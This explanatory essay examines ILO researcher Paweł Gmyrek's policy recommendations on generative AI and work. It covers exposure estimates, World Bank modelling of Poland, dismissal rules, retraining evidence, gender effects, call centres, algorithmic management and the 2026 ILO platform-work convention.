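# Paweł Gmyrek's policy recommendations on generative AI at work

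## Why does Gmyrek say that policy decides what generative AI does to work?

Paweł Gmyrek is a senior researcher in Geneva at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. He studies what generative AI, meaning AI systems that produce text, images, code or other content on request, could do to jobs, and he led the ILO's 2025 estimate of how many jobs worldwide it could affect. He and his co-authors use such estimates to advise governments, employers and trade unions. They ask for protection for people who may lose their jobs, good working conditions for those who keep them, and a say for workers in how employers introduce the tools. This advice depends on the claim that the technology does not fix the outcome in advance and that policy can still shape it.

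The ILO is tripartite, meaning governments, employers' organisations and workers' organisations run it together. It sets international labour standards, collects statistics and promotes social dialogue. Social dialogue is its term for consultation and negotiation between employers and workers, often with government taking part, and Gmyrek repeatedly recommends it as a remedy.

Gmyrek's advice appears in a handful of texts. In Working Paper 96, which the ILO published in August 2023, Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond called for policies on job quality and fair transitions, supported by dialogue and regulation. In *Generative AI and Jobs*, a revision of that paper for a Polish economics journal, Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond (2025) wrote that the outcomes of the transition are "not pre-determined" and that human decisions will shape how organisations adopt the technology. Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025)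 worked with NASK, a research institute under Poland's digital ministry, on Working Paper 140, which has the same main title and was published in May 2025. The same partnership produced a study of Polish workplaces that year. Gmyrek gives his own views in the ILO interview *Generative AI at work* and the mid-2026 article *How to measure the economy-wide impact of AI*.

The working papers carry a notice that the opinions are the authors' and not necessarily the ILO's. But the ILO's Director-General, Gilbert Houngbo, also holds that policies, institutions and social dialogue, along with technology, will determine the future of work, as the Vietnamese business newspaper Diễn đàn Doanh nghiệp (2026) reported in June.

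### What exposure measures

The central quantity in these papers is exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that generative AI could technically perform. For the 2025 index, the researchers asked 1,640 people working in Poland to rate how far generative AI could automate tasks from their own occupational group. The ratings covered 2,861 tasks, and experts reviewed a large sample of them. The team then used an AI model to extend these human judgements to the 436 occupations in the international classification.

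Each occupation has an average task score and a measure of how much its task scores vary. Data entry clerks average 0.70 with almost no variation, so nearly all their tasks are about equally open to automation. Receptionists average 0.57 with wide variation, because only some of their tasks suit the technology. The researchers count 112 occupations as exposed and sort them into four gradients. Thirteen occupations, most of them clerical, are in the top gradient.

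Gmyrek and colleagues combine the scores with employment data and estimate that about one job in four worldwide has some exposure, with 3.3% of employment in the highest category. The exposed share is 11% in low-income countries and 34% in high-income ones, where more people work in offices. Women hold more of the most exposed jobs than men.

These figures are upper limits. They cover the jobs that generative AI could affect if employers everywhere adopted it fully, and they don't account for its cost, gaps in electricity and broadband, weak digital skills or public reluctance. For example, the researchers suspect that few people want an avatar to read them the evening news. The figures also reflect the technology at the start of 2025 and exclude any jobs that AI might create.

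### From tasks to policy

The argument starts from a common idea in labour economics, that a job is a bundle of tasks, so a machine that takes over one task may or may not take over the job. This description is hard to dispute, but combining the tasks into one score for an occupation raises problems. The ILO index gives every task in an occupation equal weight, because the classifications do not record which tasks matter most or come up most often. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), which applies the index to 141 countries, cites a further criticism, that two occupations with the same average can fare quite differently. Software might take over all the exposed tasks in an occupation where they form a chain, but where they depend on a task that only a person can do, it would speed up the work around that person.

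Generative AI can also take over few occupations entirely, because nearly all of them include some tasks that need a person. In 2023 the researchers scored some clerical tasks, such as taking meeting notes and scheduling appointments, as high as 0.9. By 2025, after two years of practice, they judged those scores too optimistic because many such tasks still took substantial human effort. The 2023 results were less reassuring than their headline, though. The researchers classed 2.3% of world employment as likely to be automated and 13% as likely to be augmented, meaning that the technology does some tasks while a person continues to do the job. They called another 16.2%, more than the two combined, "the big unknown" because their method could not place it in either category.

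Even where a job's tasks stay bundled together, the bundling protects the occupation better than the people in it. Gmyrek and colleagues concede that efficiency gains may leave employers needing fewer workers, and that partial automation could reduce demand for the more exposed occupations without support for adding new tasks to those jobs. Suppose twenty clerks spend half their day on a task and software halves the time it takes. Fifteen clerks can now do the same work. The occupation survives, but five clerks have nothing to do unless the volume of work grows or the employer finds them other work.

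In the third step, what happens to the five depends on whether the employer adopts the tool, retrains its staff and redesigns the jobs. The standard example is the bank teller. Cash machines took over routine withdrawals in the 1990s, but they also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and hired tellers for advice and more complex service. The example shows that automation need not shrink an occupation. It is weaker evidence that policy matters, because on this account a commercial decision by the banks kept the tellers in work. Tellers are among the occupations whose exposure rose between 2023 and 2025.

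Employers also respond to prices. The Polish Economic Institute's *Every fifth worker in Poland holds a job most exposed* lists Poland's relatively low labour costs as a barrier to wider use of AI, since they give managers little reason to automate. Adoption also seems to depend on what the technology can do. Murugan and colleagues found that a national exposure score 0.10 higher is associated with a generative AI adoption rate 19 percentage points higher. The scores range from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg. Richer countries have both more office work and better infrastructure, so the correlation cannot isolate the effect of the technology. Still, it is evidence against the view that adoption is a free choice.

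Finally, Gmyrek writes in his 2026 article that labour market institutions, social protection, skills policies and social dialogue mediate the effects of technological change. They do this largely by changing employers' costs and the information employers have. Rules on collective dismissal make employers bear more of the cost of replacing people, public training makes it cheaper to keep them, and consultation lets employers learn what workers know about their own jobs. According to Gmyrek and colleagues, whether current workers in exposed occupations keep their jobs or are replaced by younger specialists is "largely dependent on the policies shaping this evolution".

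### Three claims of unequal strength

Gmyrek's argument combines three separate claims: that exposure to generative AI is not the same as job loss, that institutions affect outcomes, and that policy can outweigh the technology. The evidence differs considerably between them.

The distinction between exposure and job loss is well supported, partly by the definition of exposure and partly by the evidence so far. The European Training Foundation's *The Impact of AI on Labour Markets* (2026), a research review by an EU agency, reports that AI's effect on total employment is close to zero. It also says that theoretical measures often overestimate displacement because they track technical feasibility and ignore whether automation is profitable or whether people will accept it. According to Free Malaysia Today's *AI impact on jobs in M'sia depends on adoption, reskilling* (2026), the World Bank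 makes the same distinction for Malaysia, where about 45% of workers have medium or high exposure.

Exposure may still be harmful, because an overall effect near zero can hide losses in particular occupations. The European Training Foundation also found slower employment growth in occupations at higher risk of automation, and Murugan and colleagues point to recent studies in which exposure predicted falling employment. The European review was complete by December 2025, so it doesn't cover the tools that employers acquired in 2026.

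The claim that institutions affect outcomes has reasonable support, though the evidence is stronger for the quality of jobs than for their number. The European Training Foundation concludes that institutions and regulation generally shape AI's effects, and that poor working conditions often result from management choices rather than the technology itself. This conclusion synthesizes many studies with different methods, however, and does not estimate how much institutions matter.

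Gmyrek seldom states outright that policy can outweigh the technology. He is usually more careful, writing in the 2026 article that "technology alone does not determine outcomes". In the ILO interview, he goes further and says that whether generative AI brings development or exclusion depends on our ability to manage the transition. To show that policy can outweigh the technology, one would have to show that a realistic change in policy affects employment or incomes more than a realistic change in what AI can do. The closest test is a model of the Polish economy that Gmyrek helped to build.

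### The World Bank's model of Poland

In June 2026 the World Bank published *Navigating the Age of AI*, a report on Poland and the first country study to use its new model, MANAGE-AI. This is a computable general equilibrium model, a system of equations in which firms, households and government respond to one another through prices, so that a change in one industry affects wages, investment and tax revenue in the rest of the economy. *The Macroeconomic Impacts of AI* (2026), a notice for a World Bank session on the framework, explains that the modellers treat AI as a form of capital that combines data, software and other intangible assets, and use the ILO–NASK index to vary the scope for substitution by sector. Gmyrek spent about a year and a half working with the Bank's teams on this work.

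The World Bank's *AI could boost Poland's economy by up to 12% by 2035* (2026) projects that AI will raise Poland's real GDP by between 1.3% and 12.1% by 2035. The size of the gain depends on how fast businesses invest, how well workers can adjust and how supportive policy is. About 8% of Polish firms use AI today.

The figures for jobs vary even more. TVP World's *World Bank: AI could lift Poland's GDP 12% by 2035* reports that employment in 2035 falls only 3,000 jobs short if workers and new entrants can shift between sectors, but 341,000 short if they cannot easily do so. High growth does not rule out the larger loss. Nowak (2026), in *AI napędzi polską gospodarkę, ale są też koszty*, an article on the Polish news site Forsal, reports the 12% gain in GDP together with a fall of more than 340,000 jobs.

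The two figures, 338,000 jobs apart, differ in labour mobility, which policy may influence but which is not itself a policy, so the gap is not a clear measure of the value of good policy. The more favourable scenario is labelled "policy-consistent, high-mobility", so the modellers did make some assumption about policy, but the World Bank's announcement of the results does not list the measures this covers. The Bank recommends reskilling, active labour market programmes and transition support, but gives no job figure for any of them.

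The good scenario also requires considerable mobility. In that scenario, employment in finance and insurance ends up 24.8% below the baseline while construction grows. The total shortfall of 3,000 therefore depends on people who would have worked in banks and insurance companies moving, directly or through a chain of other moves, into quite different work. The model supports Gmyrek if retraining can bring that about; otherwise, the figure of 341,000 is more realistic. The simulation cannot be used to test whether retraining would work, because it assumes a level of mobility. It also does not independently confirm the exposure argument, since it uses the same index.

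### If the tools keep improving

Working Paper 140 describes the technology of early 2025, when Gmyrek and colleagues noted that language models were gaining some ability to carry out multi-step tasks on their own. As of December 2026, AI agents, which are built to do this, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *Fostering AI Resilience in the EU Labour Market* warned in March 2026 that AI is improving at a pace with few parallels, that the best models match or exceed experts in several domains, and that they affect the non-routine office work that earlier automation mostly spared.

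The second step of the argument is that if most jobs include something only a person can do, employers have a reason to keep the person and redesign the job. That reason weakens as AI agents take on longer sequences of tasks, and policy may then affect the pace of change more than its direction.

One answer is that firms don't necessarily adopt AI just because it is capable, and the low share of Polish firms using it supports this for now. But slow adoption only allows more time to respond; it doesn't determine the eventual outcome. In the journal version of the 2023 paper, Gmyrek and colleagues gave another answer: they expected growing capabilities to enlarge both the automation and the augmentation categories, but the broad pattern of their findings to hold for the coming years. This was a forecast, although they had declined to predict how the technology would develop, and agents are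 the kind of development most likely to prove it wrong.

Even if AI comes to perform most of the tasks in exposed jobs, somebody still has to decide who receives the income it generates and who bears the cost of the change. Gmyrek says of the Polish model that models can be used to identify likely scenarios, but that deciding how to share the gains and costs takes a political process involving governments, employers and workers. In Poland, the World Bank expects the gains to go disproportionately to the owners of capital. According to Interia Biznes' *Spadek zatrudnienia to nie koniec. AI może odbić się na systemie podatkowym*, the Bank's report predicts lower revenue from income tax and social contributions and higher revenue from company taxes. Social insurance would then have less money just as more people came to need it, unless the government transferred some of the company tax revenue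 to it.

On this reply, as AI becomes more capable and fewer tasks remain for people, retraining and job redesign matter less, while taxation and income protection matter more. Gmyrek's preference for settling such matters by tripartite negotiation needs a further argument, because a parliament can change a tax without the consent of employers or unions, and many of the people with most at stake, such as those who have not yet found a first job, belong to neither group.

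## What should be done where jobs may be lost or never created?

Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond give their advice on job losses in section 5.1 of Working Paper 96 and return to it in the 2025 journal version. They want employers to consult their workers before dismissing anyone, and to prefer redeployment and training to dismissal. Where jobs are still lost, they want social protection and training programmes to limit the damage. They are also concerned that office jobs may never appear in poorer countries, and they draw attention to infrastructure and skills there.

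### Rules on dismissal

The legal model is a pair of ILO instruments from 1982. The 2023 paper cites the Termination of Employment Convention (No. 158), while the journal version cites the accompanying Recommendation (No. 166). Only the convention is legally binding, and only on countries that ratify it.

The preamble to the ILO's *C158 Termination of Employment Convention, 1982* gives technological change as one reason for new standards. The Convention requires a valid reason for dismissal, which can include the operational needs of the business, so a firm may lawfully dismiss clerks whose work software has taken over. It must first tell workers' representatives why it plans to dismiss people, how many and over what period, and consult them on ways to avoid the dismissals or reduce the harm to workers. It must also notify the public authorities.

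The Recommendation suggests that employers consider a hiring freeze, internal transfers, retraining, voluntary early retirement, shorter hours and a slower reduction in staff through normal departures. If employers still dismiss workers, they should select them by criteria set in advance where possible, and give them some priority when next hiring for similar work. Gmyrek and colleagues list fair selection and priority in rehiring among the requirements for collective dismissals, but neither is in the binding text.

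Only about 35 of the ILO's 187 member states have ratified the binding text, and India, the Philippines and Poland are not among them. An archived copy from the ILO (1982) lists the Convention's status as "No conclusions", because employers and workers could not agree on whether it was still up to date. This is an awkward precedent for the ILO, which recommends settling such matters through negotiation between governments, employers and workers.

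Ratifying countries may also limit the duties to consult and notify to dismissals above a certain number or share of the workforce. Job losses from automation may often fall below such thresholds. *Automatic Reaction*, a study of Dutch firms by Bessen, Goos and colleagues, found that automation's effects were more gradual than those of mass layoffs and displaced far fewer workers. A firm that dismisses a few clerks every quarter might never have to consult anyone. Contractors can fall outside the rules entirely. HRD's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (2026) describes how Commonwealth Bank of Australia scaled back an offshore contract after introducing AI. Hundreds of jobs went without a formal layoff process at the bank itself, although Australia has ratified the Convention.

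The economic case for such rules is that they make employers bear some of the costs that dismissals impose on others, such as unemployment benefits and lower future earnings. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a theoretical paper, adds that firms also ignore the spending lost when they replace workers. Suppose ten firms share a market, and replacing one worker saves a firm 40 but reduces spending in that market by 60. The firm bears only a tenth of the lost spending, so it gains 34. If all ten firms replace a worker, each saves 40 but loses 60. In the model, falling wages do not remove the problem.

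This supports charging firms for displacement, though it doesn't show that consultation is the right way to do it. A levy would be more direct. In *Generative AI, Jobs, and Policy Response*, a brief Gmyrek did not co-write, Adamoli, Berg and colleagues (2023) proposed a state-managed fund that companies would pay into according to how many jobs they displace with AI. But someone would have to decide which job losses AI caused, and firms facing a levy would have an incentive to blame something else.

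### What a lost job costs

Gmyrek and colleagues take the size of the loss from another version of the Dutch study. They write that workers made redundant by automation lost 9% of one year's wage over five years, and that benefits made up only part of it. For a clerk on €40,000 a year, that is €3,600 in total, or €720 a year. On this reading, the loss is about one month's pay, which is a weak argument for stronger protection.

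But *What happens to workers at firms that automate* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) estimated the average loss among incumbent workers at firms that automated, including those who kept their jobs. The loss to those who left must be larger. If one incumbent in ten lost their job and those people bore the entire loss, each would be €36,000 worse off, or 90% of a year's pay. The one in ten is only an illustration, but figures for people who did lose their jobs also show large losses. In Washington State, workers displaced during the Great Recession were still earning 16% less after five years than comparable workers in stable employment. For the clerk, that would be €6,400 in the fifth year alone.

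Gmyrek and colleagues understate their own case when they apply the 9% figure to redundant workers. Read correctly, the study supports concentrating help on the people who leave. It also suggests that unemployment insurance and job placement would address the loss more directly than wage subsidies, because the loss came from fewer days worked, with little change in wage rates. The losses were greater for older and middle-educated workers and in smaller firms.

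Bessen and colleagues found no such losses when firms invested in computers, which is a reason not to use the study here at all. Generative AI automates tasks, but it is also software that people mostly use at a computer, so either the automation result or the computer result might be the better guide. The data end in 2016, so they cannot show which.

The case for income support also rests on wider evidence, which Janine Berg, an ILO economist and Gmyrek's co-author, reviews in the blog post *Minimizing the negative effects of AI-induced technological unemployment*. She reports that unemployment, whatever its cause, leaves a lasting "scar" of lower earnings and repeated job loss, and that benefits reduce it by giving people time to find a decent job. Her example is the American telephone industry, which employed over 300,000 people in the 1920s before mechanised switchboards cut employment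 by 80%. Young women entering the labour market found other work, but the operators who lost their jobs were more likely to be unemployed than their peers, and many of those who found work earned less.

These measures all depend on workers having formal jobs. More than two-thirds of workers in Bolivia, Peru and Honduras are informal, according to *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026). Most of them have no insurance to claim and no contract, so dismissal rules don't protect them.

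### Does retraining work?

In the ILO interview, Gmyrek says that women, clerical workers, young people, and older workers without digital skills need special attention. He recommends systematic retraining for them, along with income protection and help getting back into work. The success of these measures matters because job losses in the World Bank's model of Poland depended on how easily people could change sector.

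The most relevant evidence comes from a US study, *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman and colleagues, 2025), which compared people who trained under federal programmes with similar people who received only help with job search. Workers from highly exposed occupations earned more after training, though their gains were about a quarter smaller than those of less exposed workers. Exposed workers who trained for occupations that use AI heavily gained 29% less than those who chose more general training. These results are encouraging for retraining in general, but less so for the popular idea of teaching clerks to work with AI.

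The study covers training between 2012 and 2023, so nearly all of these people were looking for work before employers had generative AI. It is less clear whether a course still helps when the occupation it leads to is changing too. The ILO's *Generative AI and labour markets in ASEAN* (2026), a brief on the Association of Southeast Asian Nations that Gmyrek commented on but did not write, gives some reason for doubt. In the exposed sectors it examined, young graduates generally fared worse than older ones, and it concludes that more education alone may not offset the difficulty of getting into those sectors.

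### Women's jobs and care work

In high-income countries, 9.6% of women's jobs are in the top exposure category, against 3.5% of men's, largely because women do most of the clerical work. The ILO also finds a gap across Southeast Asia, where it puts the shares at 4.8% and 2.3%. In Thailand and the Philippines, women are around three to four times as likely as men to hold such jobs. Gmyrek says in his ILO interview that the high-income figures have risen from 7.8% and 2.9% in 2023. Some of that rise may reflect a change of method, since an AI model alone produced the 2023 scores, but the gap between women and men appears with both methods.

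Gmyrek and colleagues warn that concentrated job losses could undo progress in women's employment unless demand grows in other occupations where many women work. Care is the obvious candidate. Berg recommends training people for care work and investing public and private money in it, and Adamoli and colleagues describe care as an underfunded sector that could provide good jobs.

However, many care jobs are badly paid, while the threatened office jobs are often fairly good, so a bank clerk who became a home carer would probably take a pay cut. Berg herself says that the Latin American jobs at risk tend to be formal, salaried posts in banking, insurance or the public sector. The ILO also found that in several Southeast Asian countries, average hourly pay tends to rise with exposure to generative AI, although it peaks just below the top exposure category.

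Supporters of the proposal can answer that the investment should also fix low pay. Governments fund much of the care sector, so they can raise its wages as well as its staffing. But they would have to find the money while revenue from income tax and social contributions falls, as it does in the Polish projections. The plan would also leave women concentrated in one kind of work, and such concentration is why they are so exposed to generative AI.

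### Jobs that never appear

Gmyrek and colleagues show across countries that as incomes rise, the share of people in elementary occupations falls and the share in clerical, technical and professional work grows. They argue that generative AI could interrupt this pattern. Their 2023 estimates put only 0.4% of employment in low-income countries at risk of automation. The greater danger there is "that certain jobs will never be created", and women would miss out most, because clerical work has been a common route into employment for them. In *Disruption without Dividend?*, Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026) call this a "white-collar bypass" and compare it to premature deindustrialisation, in which factory employment starts to shrink before a country has grown rich from it.

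The argument relies on comparing rich and poor countries and assumes that the poor ones would otherwise have followed the same path. It is also hard to test, because surveys don't count jobs that were never created. Southeast Asia is a good place to look for evidence, since many of its economies are moving into office work. The ILO estimates that employment in exposed occupations there grew from 66 million in 2017 to 80 million in 2025, or from 20.9% to 22.9% of all jobs. The most exposed occupations also kept increasing their share of employment, though their growth slowed after 2022.

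On these figures, the region as a whole has not bypassed office work, but this is an early test. Even in Singapore, which is far ahead of its neighbours in readiness for AI, 71.5% of firms surveyed in early 2026 had not begun to adopt it.

The advice on infrastructure comes from a 2024 study of Latin America that Gmyrek led for the ILO and the World Bank. It estimated that 26% to 38% of jobs were exposed to generative AI. As Montes-Rojas and colleagues summarise it, 2% to 5% of jobs faced a risk of automation and 8% to 14% could become more productive. Nearly half of the jobs in the second group could not benefit because workers lacked basic digital technology at work. Most workers in the jobs at risk of automation already used computers.

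Gmyrek and colleagues extended this work to 49 countries in 2026. They found that people without internet access hold 66.9 million of the 441.8 million jobs that AI could assist. Nearly all shop assistants in Poland are online, compared with 4.3% in Guinea-Bissau. In low-income countries, however, 72% of graduates whose jobs are at risk of automation have internet access, so AI may disrupt jobs there before it brings benefits.

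This answers the objection to broadband spending that poor connections at least shield people from automation. If most of the people at risk are already online, new connections will mainly reach those who stand to gain. The measure is rough, though, because the surveys record whether a person or household has internet access, while an employer's ability to replace a clerk depends on the employer's own equipment. For 18 countries, the access data are estimates from a statistical model.

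Unreliable electricity is also a problem. Gmyrek and colleagues cite World Bank survey data in which 49% of registered firms in developing countries had power cuts, on an average of 4.5 days a month. A 2026 paper by Gmyrek and colleagues shows that workers in poorer countries do less analytical work than people with the same job title elsewhere, so standard exposure scores probably overstate both how much AI threatens their jobs and how much it can help them.

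Gmyrek and colleagues point to M-Pesa, the Kenyan mobile money service, as a more hopeful precedent. It grew out of the spread of mobile phones and created a network of 110,000 agents. Whether AI does anything similar depends on how firms use it. In a model by Montes-Rojas and colleagues, cheaper AI expands formal employment if it complements formal workers and pushes people towards informal work if it replaces them. Better infrastructure makes AI easier to use in both cases, which is a reason to combine infrastructure with labour policy. The ILO says Southeast Asian governments have so far neglected labour policy in favour of skills and adoption.

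### Call centres

Call centres are the clearest example of Gmyrek's warning. In their 2023 research, Gmyrek and colleagues listed call-centre work among the occupations open to automation and noted that India and the Philippines dominate the global industry. The industry employed half a million people in the Philippines in 2016, 53% of them women. Gmyrek and colleagues also suggested that expertise in outsourced business services might support new industries.

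So far the Philippine industry has kept growing. According to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*, major American companies have cut thousands of support jobs at home, while employment in the Philippine call-centre sector nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to two million. That implies about a million workers in 2016, twice the number Gmyrek and colleagues give, so Outsource Accelerator's count probably includes other outsourced services. The trend in call centres themselves may be weaker.

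One explanation for the growth is that AI makes it easier to send work abroad. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when language is less of a barrier. If so, Filipino workers are gaining some of the jobs that richer countries lose, but only for as long as a person with AI is better value than AI alone. But on one large online marketplace, the number of outsourced service jobs fell by an average of 39% after ChatGPT appeared, according to research that Gmyrek and colleagues cite. By 2025, though, the Philippine industry as a whole had not suffered the losses that the 2023 research warned of.

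### Getting a first job

Young Filipinos are doing less well than these totals suggest. The ILO found that the number of young people in highly exposed clerical occupations fell sharply in the Philippines and Thailand between 2022 and 2024, although youth employment in highly exposed occupations continued to grow in Viet Nam. Neither youth unemployment nor the share of young people outside work, education and training rose in the Philippines or Thailand. Some may have stayed in education or found other work, and the ILO did not attribute the fall to AI. By August, however, it held that AI makes it harder for young people to land a first job, according to Swissinfo's *AI inhibits job prospects of young people, says Geneva-based ILO* (2026).

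This is the reverse of what happened to telephone operators, where newcomers adapted and established workers suffered. Gmyrek's advice suits the operators' case better, because consultation and fair selection protect people who already have a job, and unemployment insurance usually requires a record of contributions. The Recommendation may make matters worse for newcomers, since a hiring freeze is among the first measures it lists for avoiding dismissals. An employer who follows it could keep every current clerk by hiring no school-leavers for several years. Gmyrek names young people as a priority for training, but a course cannot replace the entry-level job where they would have learned the work.

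## How should AI be introduced for workers who keep their jobs?

Dismissal rules and retraining do not help a clerk who keeps her job but must now work at a pace set by software. Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond therefore gave job quality its own section (5.2) in Working Paper 96. They left that section out of the 2025 journal version, so the working paper remains their fullest treatment of the subject.

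Gmyrek and his co-authors expected generative AI to change many more jobs than it eliminates. UN DESA's *AI is more likely to improve the quality of jobs*, a United Nations summary of their study, reports that the greatest effect is likely to be on job quality, notably work intensity (how fast and hard people must work) and autonomy (their freedom to decide how to do the job). The title is more positive than the finding, since both can get worse as well as better.

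A tool that takes over dull tasks can leave people with more interesting work, but an employer can also use it to make them work faster or to take decisions away from them. The effect depends largely on which tasks the tool takes over. Karimova (2026), in *AI Systems at Work*, an ILO working paper on stress and mental health, cites research which found that control matters most in highly skilled tasks, and that software can do simple, repetitive ones without reducing a worker's autonomy. For example, a customer-service agent loses little by no longer typing up call notes, but loses part of the skill of the job if they can no longer decide on refunds.

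### How algorithmic management works

Algorithmic management is the use of software and tracked data to assign, pace, monitor or evaluate work. Gmyrek and colleagues give the example of warehouses that use "voice-picking". The system directs workers to each product, collects data as they fetch it, and uses the data to monitor them and set their pace. The workers cannot organise their own work and have little chance to discuss it with a manager, according to the United Nations' *Mind the AI Divide* (2024), which Berg co-wrote. This makes mistakes hard to correct. If a pallet blocks an aisle, for example, the system may record only that the worker was slow.

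The report warns that generative AI may have a similar effect in banking, insurance, social services and customer service. In slides on the 2023 study, Gmyrek and colleagues list scheduling, monitoring, coaching and evaluation as uses of AI that affect job quality. They quote a worker who could solve the problem on many calls, but "they have removed my ability to modify equipment or processes".

Such tools are already common in ordinary firms. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed 6,047 managers in six of them, and 74% said their firm used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate employees. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?*, an article on a legal blog, gives the share as 90% in the United States and 79% on average in the European countries surveyed. Because one tool is enough for a firm to be counted, these figures include firms that only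 track working time as well as firms where software scores every call.

### One team, two uses of the same tool

In a hypothetical example, ten customer-service agents each answer 40 messages a day and spend ten minutes on each, or 400 minutes per agent. Their employer buys an AI tool that drafts replies and cuts the time per message to eight minutes, which saves each agent 80 minutes a day.

If the employer offers the tool as a drafting aid, agents choose when to use it, correct its mistakes and spend the time this saves on customers with complicated problems. The employer gains too, though it may only see fewer complaints later.

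Now suppose the employer uses the same tool to set targets and score staff. The daily target rises to 50 messages, which fills the 400 minutes again, and the software ranks agents by how many they complete. An agent who spends 28 minutes helping a newly widowed customer close an account will finish two or three messages short, and the score won't show why. The agents' work is also less varied, because they now spend all day checking drafts.

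Nobody loses a job in either case, and the occupation has the same exposure score in both.

### What the ILO's paper on stress found

Karimova's April 2026 paper is about psychosocial risks, which are aspects of how work is designed or managed that make stress more likely. It highlights three that AI creates or worsens: intrusive surveillance, loss of autonomy, and excessive data collection with too little transparency.

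The most direct evidence is an American survey of 1,273 workers. Among those whose employers monitored their productivity "all the time", 46% agreed that they worked too fast, compared with 15% of those whose employers never monitored them electronically. Of those constantly monitored, 53% felt anxious at work at least some of the time. Monitoring may not be the cause, since employers may monitor most closely in jobs that were already fast. A German survey of 8,000 employees suggests that working conditions get worse when technology makes more of the decisions, and that too little autonomy is a long-term risk to mental health.

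Karimova deliberately leaves out the benefits of AI, so we can't conclude from the paper whether AI makes work more stressful on balance. The paper's legal contribution is stronger. Safety rules tend to assume that designers can identify and remove hazards before anyone uses the equipment, but some risks of AI appear only in use. For example, a target of 50 messages may seem harmless at first but become a hazard once workers stop receiving the easy ones.

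### Giving workers a say

Gmyrek and colleagues name several channels for worker voice, meaning workers' influence over how employers design, introduce and use technology. Works councils, elected bodies that represent a company's employees, can discuss a system with management before the company introduces it. Unions and employers can write rules for its use into collective agreements. Where neither exists, managers can still involve teams informally.

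Gmyrek and colleagues' reason is that workers know their jobs best. The agents in the example know which messages need a personal reply and which look routine but usually lead to a second complaint. A manager who buys software based on a demonstration may not know either of these things.

This is a good reason to ask workers, but it doesn't alone show that they should have any power over the decision. A stronger argument for giving them power is that people share what they know only when it is safe. Agents who know how to answer faster have good reason to keep quiet if the employer will respond by raising the target. A collective agreement that rules out individual scoring removes that fear, whereas a manager's informal promise may last only until that manager is replaced.

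Workers may also know their jobs well but understand little about the software. The United Nations report therefore recommends developing AI skills among unions and employers' organisations, and ensuring that workers and managers know what data a system collects, how much autonomy it leaves workers and how to seek redress.

### Why ethics codes are not enough

Gmyrek and colleagues do not think that voluntary standards for ethical AI can replace law. A company can sign such a standard, apply it selectively and face no penalty, and a worker whom AI software has scored unfairly cannot sue under it. Karimova found many guidelines and ethics frameworks around the world but few binding laws on AI.

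Gmyrek and colleagues support or cite legal measures such as limits on monitoring, workers' access to the data employers hold on them, reviews after deployment, and recourse against automated dismissal. They also favour having tripartite bodies draft the rules. In the later ILO interview, Gmyrek also calls for clear guidance on prohibited uses.

Some of these measures are already law, but the laws seldom cover all workers. The table draws mainly on Karimova, and on Wolters Kluwer for automated decisions.

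| Measure | Example | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on monitoring | Switzerland bans systems that monitor employees' behaviour | Employers may still monitor performance and security |
| Access to data | EU data protection law lets people see the personal data that others hold on them | Each worker has to make the request |
| Review after deployment | The EU AI Act requires continuing risk assessment of high-risk systems | The European Commission announced a delay from August 2026 to December 2027 |
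| Recourse against automated dismissal | EU data protection law covers decisions based solely on automated processing | A manager's involvement may take a decision outside the rule |
| Prohibited uses | The EU AI Act bans systems that infer emotions at work | It allows medical and safety uses |
| Rules from tripartite bodies | The ILO's 2026 convention on platform work | It covers platforms only and is not yet in force |

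Switzerland's data protection commissioner admits that behaviour and performance are difficult to separate under the country's ban, and courts decide case by case. In the example, the employer could probably count the messages each agent answers, but logging every keystroke might be illegal.

The EU AI Act treats systems that evaluate workers as high-risk, so employers who use them have extra duties, such as telling the affected workers and their representatives before the system goes into use. These duties would generally apply to the scoring system in the example but not to the drafting aid, which is roughly the distinction Gmyrek and colleagues want. Until the duties take effect, national law matters more. Italy has required employers since 2025 to tell employees when they use AI. A Brazilian bill, still a draft in April 2026, would go further and give anyone affected by an AI system an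 explanation of its decisions and a human review.

General AI laws mostly regulate a product and its supply chain. An employer is a "deployer" under the EU Act, and employees have little part in the process. HRD's *AI adoption raises psychosocial risks at work, ILO warns* quotes the ILO as saying that no comprehensive legislation yet deals with AI-related changes to work, and that regulation on autonomy, dignity and transparency is lacking. Existing rules do more to limit what employers may observe than what they may demand of workers. None of the AI laws in the table would stop the employer from raising the target to 50.

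### Data labellers and the platform convention

AI also depends on people who label images, moderate content, and rate or edit the output of language models. According to the United Nations report, there may be tens of millions of them, many in developing countries. Studies of Americans who do this work on online platforms regularly find median earnings of about $2 to $3 an hour, below the federal minimum wage of $7.25. In India, platform workers earned two-thirds less than employees doing similar data work. Content moderators often suffer from anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress after repeatedly viewing violence and abuse.

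Many labellers find work through digital platforms, which hire them as independent contractors and manage them largely by algorithm. On 12 June 2026, the International Labour Conference, the annual meeting of the ILO's member states, adopted a binding convention on platform work by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026) describes it as the first global treaty to set binding labour standards for gig work. The convention covers employees and the self-employed, whether they work online or in person, and Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists data work among the kinds of work it includes.

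Under the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), or Convention No. 193, platforms must tell workers and their representatives about automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about their work. Workers can request a written explanation of significant decisions that harm them. They can also ask for a review if the platform withholds pay, closes their account or ends their engagement. They have a right to ask for access to their personal data and to ask for it to be corrected or deleted.

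How much human judgement a review must include is open to dispute. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, describes the requirement as meaningful human review. The Convention's text requires only a review "as appropriate" and "appropriate human involvement". De Stefano assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, so this reading is expert but not neutral. Bot Populi, a website on digital policy, points out that platforms need not disclose the objectives built into their systems or the categories of data they use.

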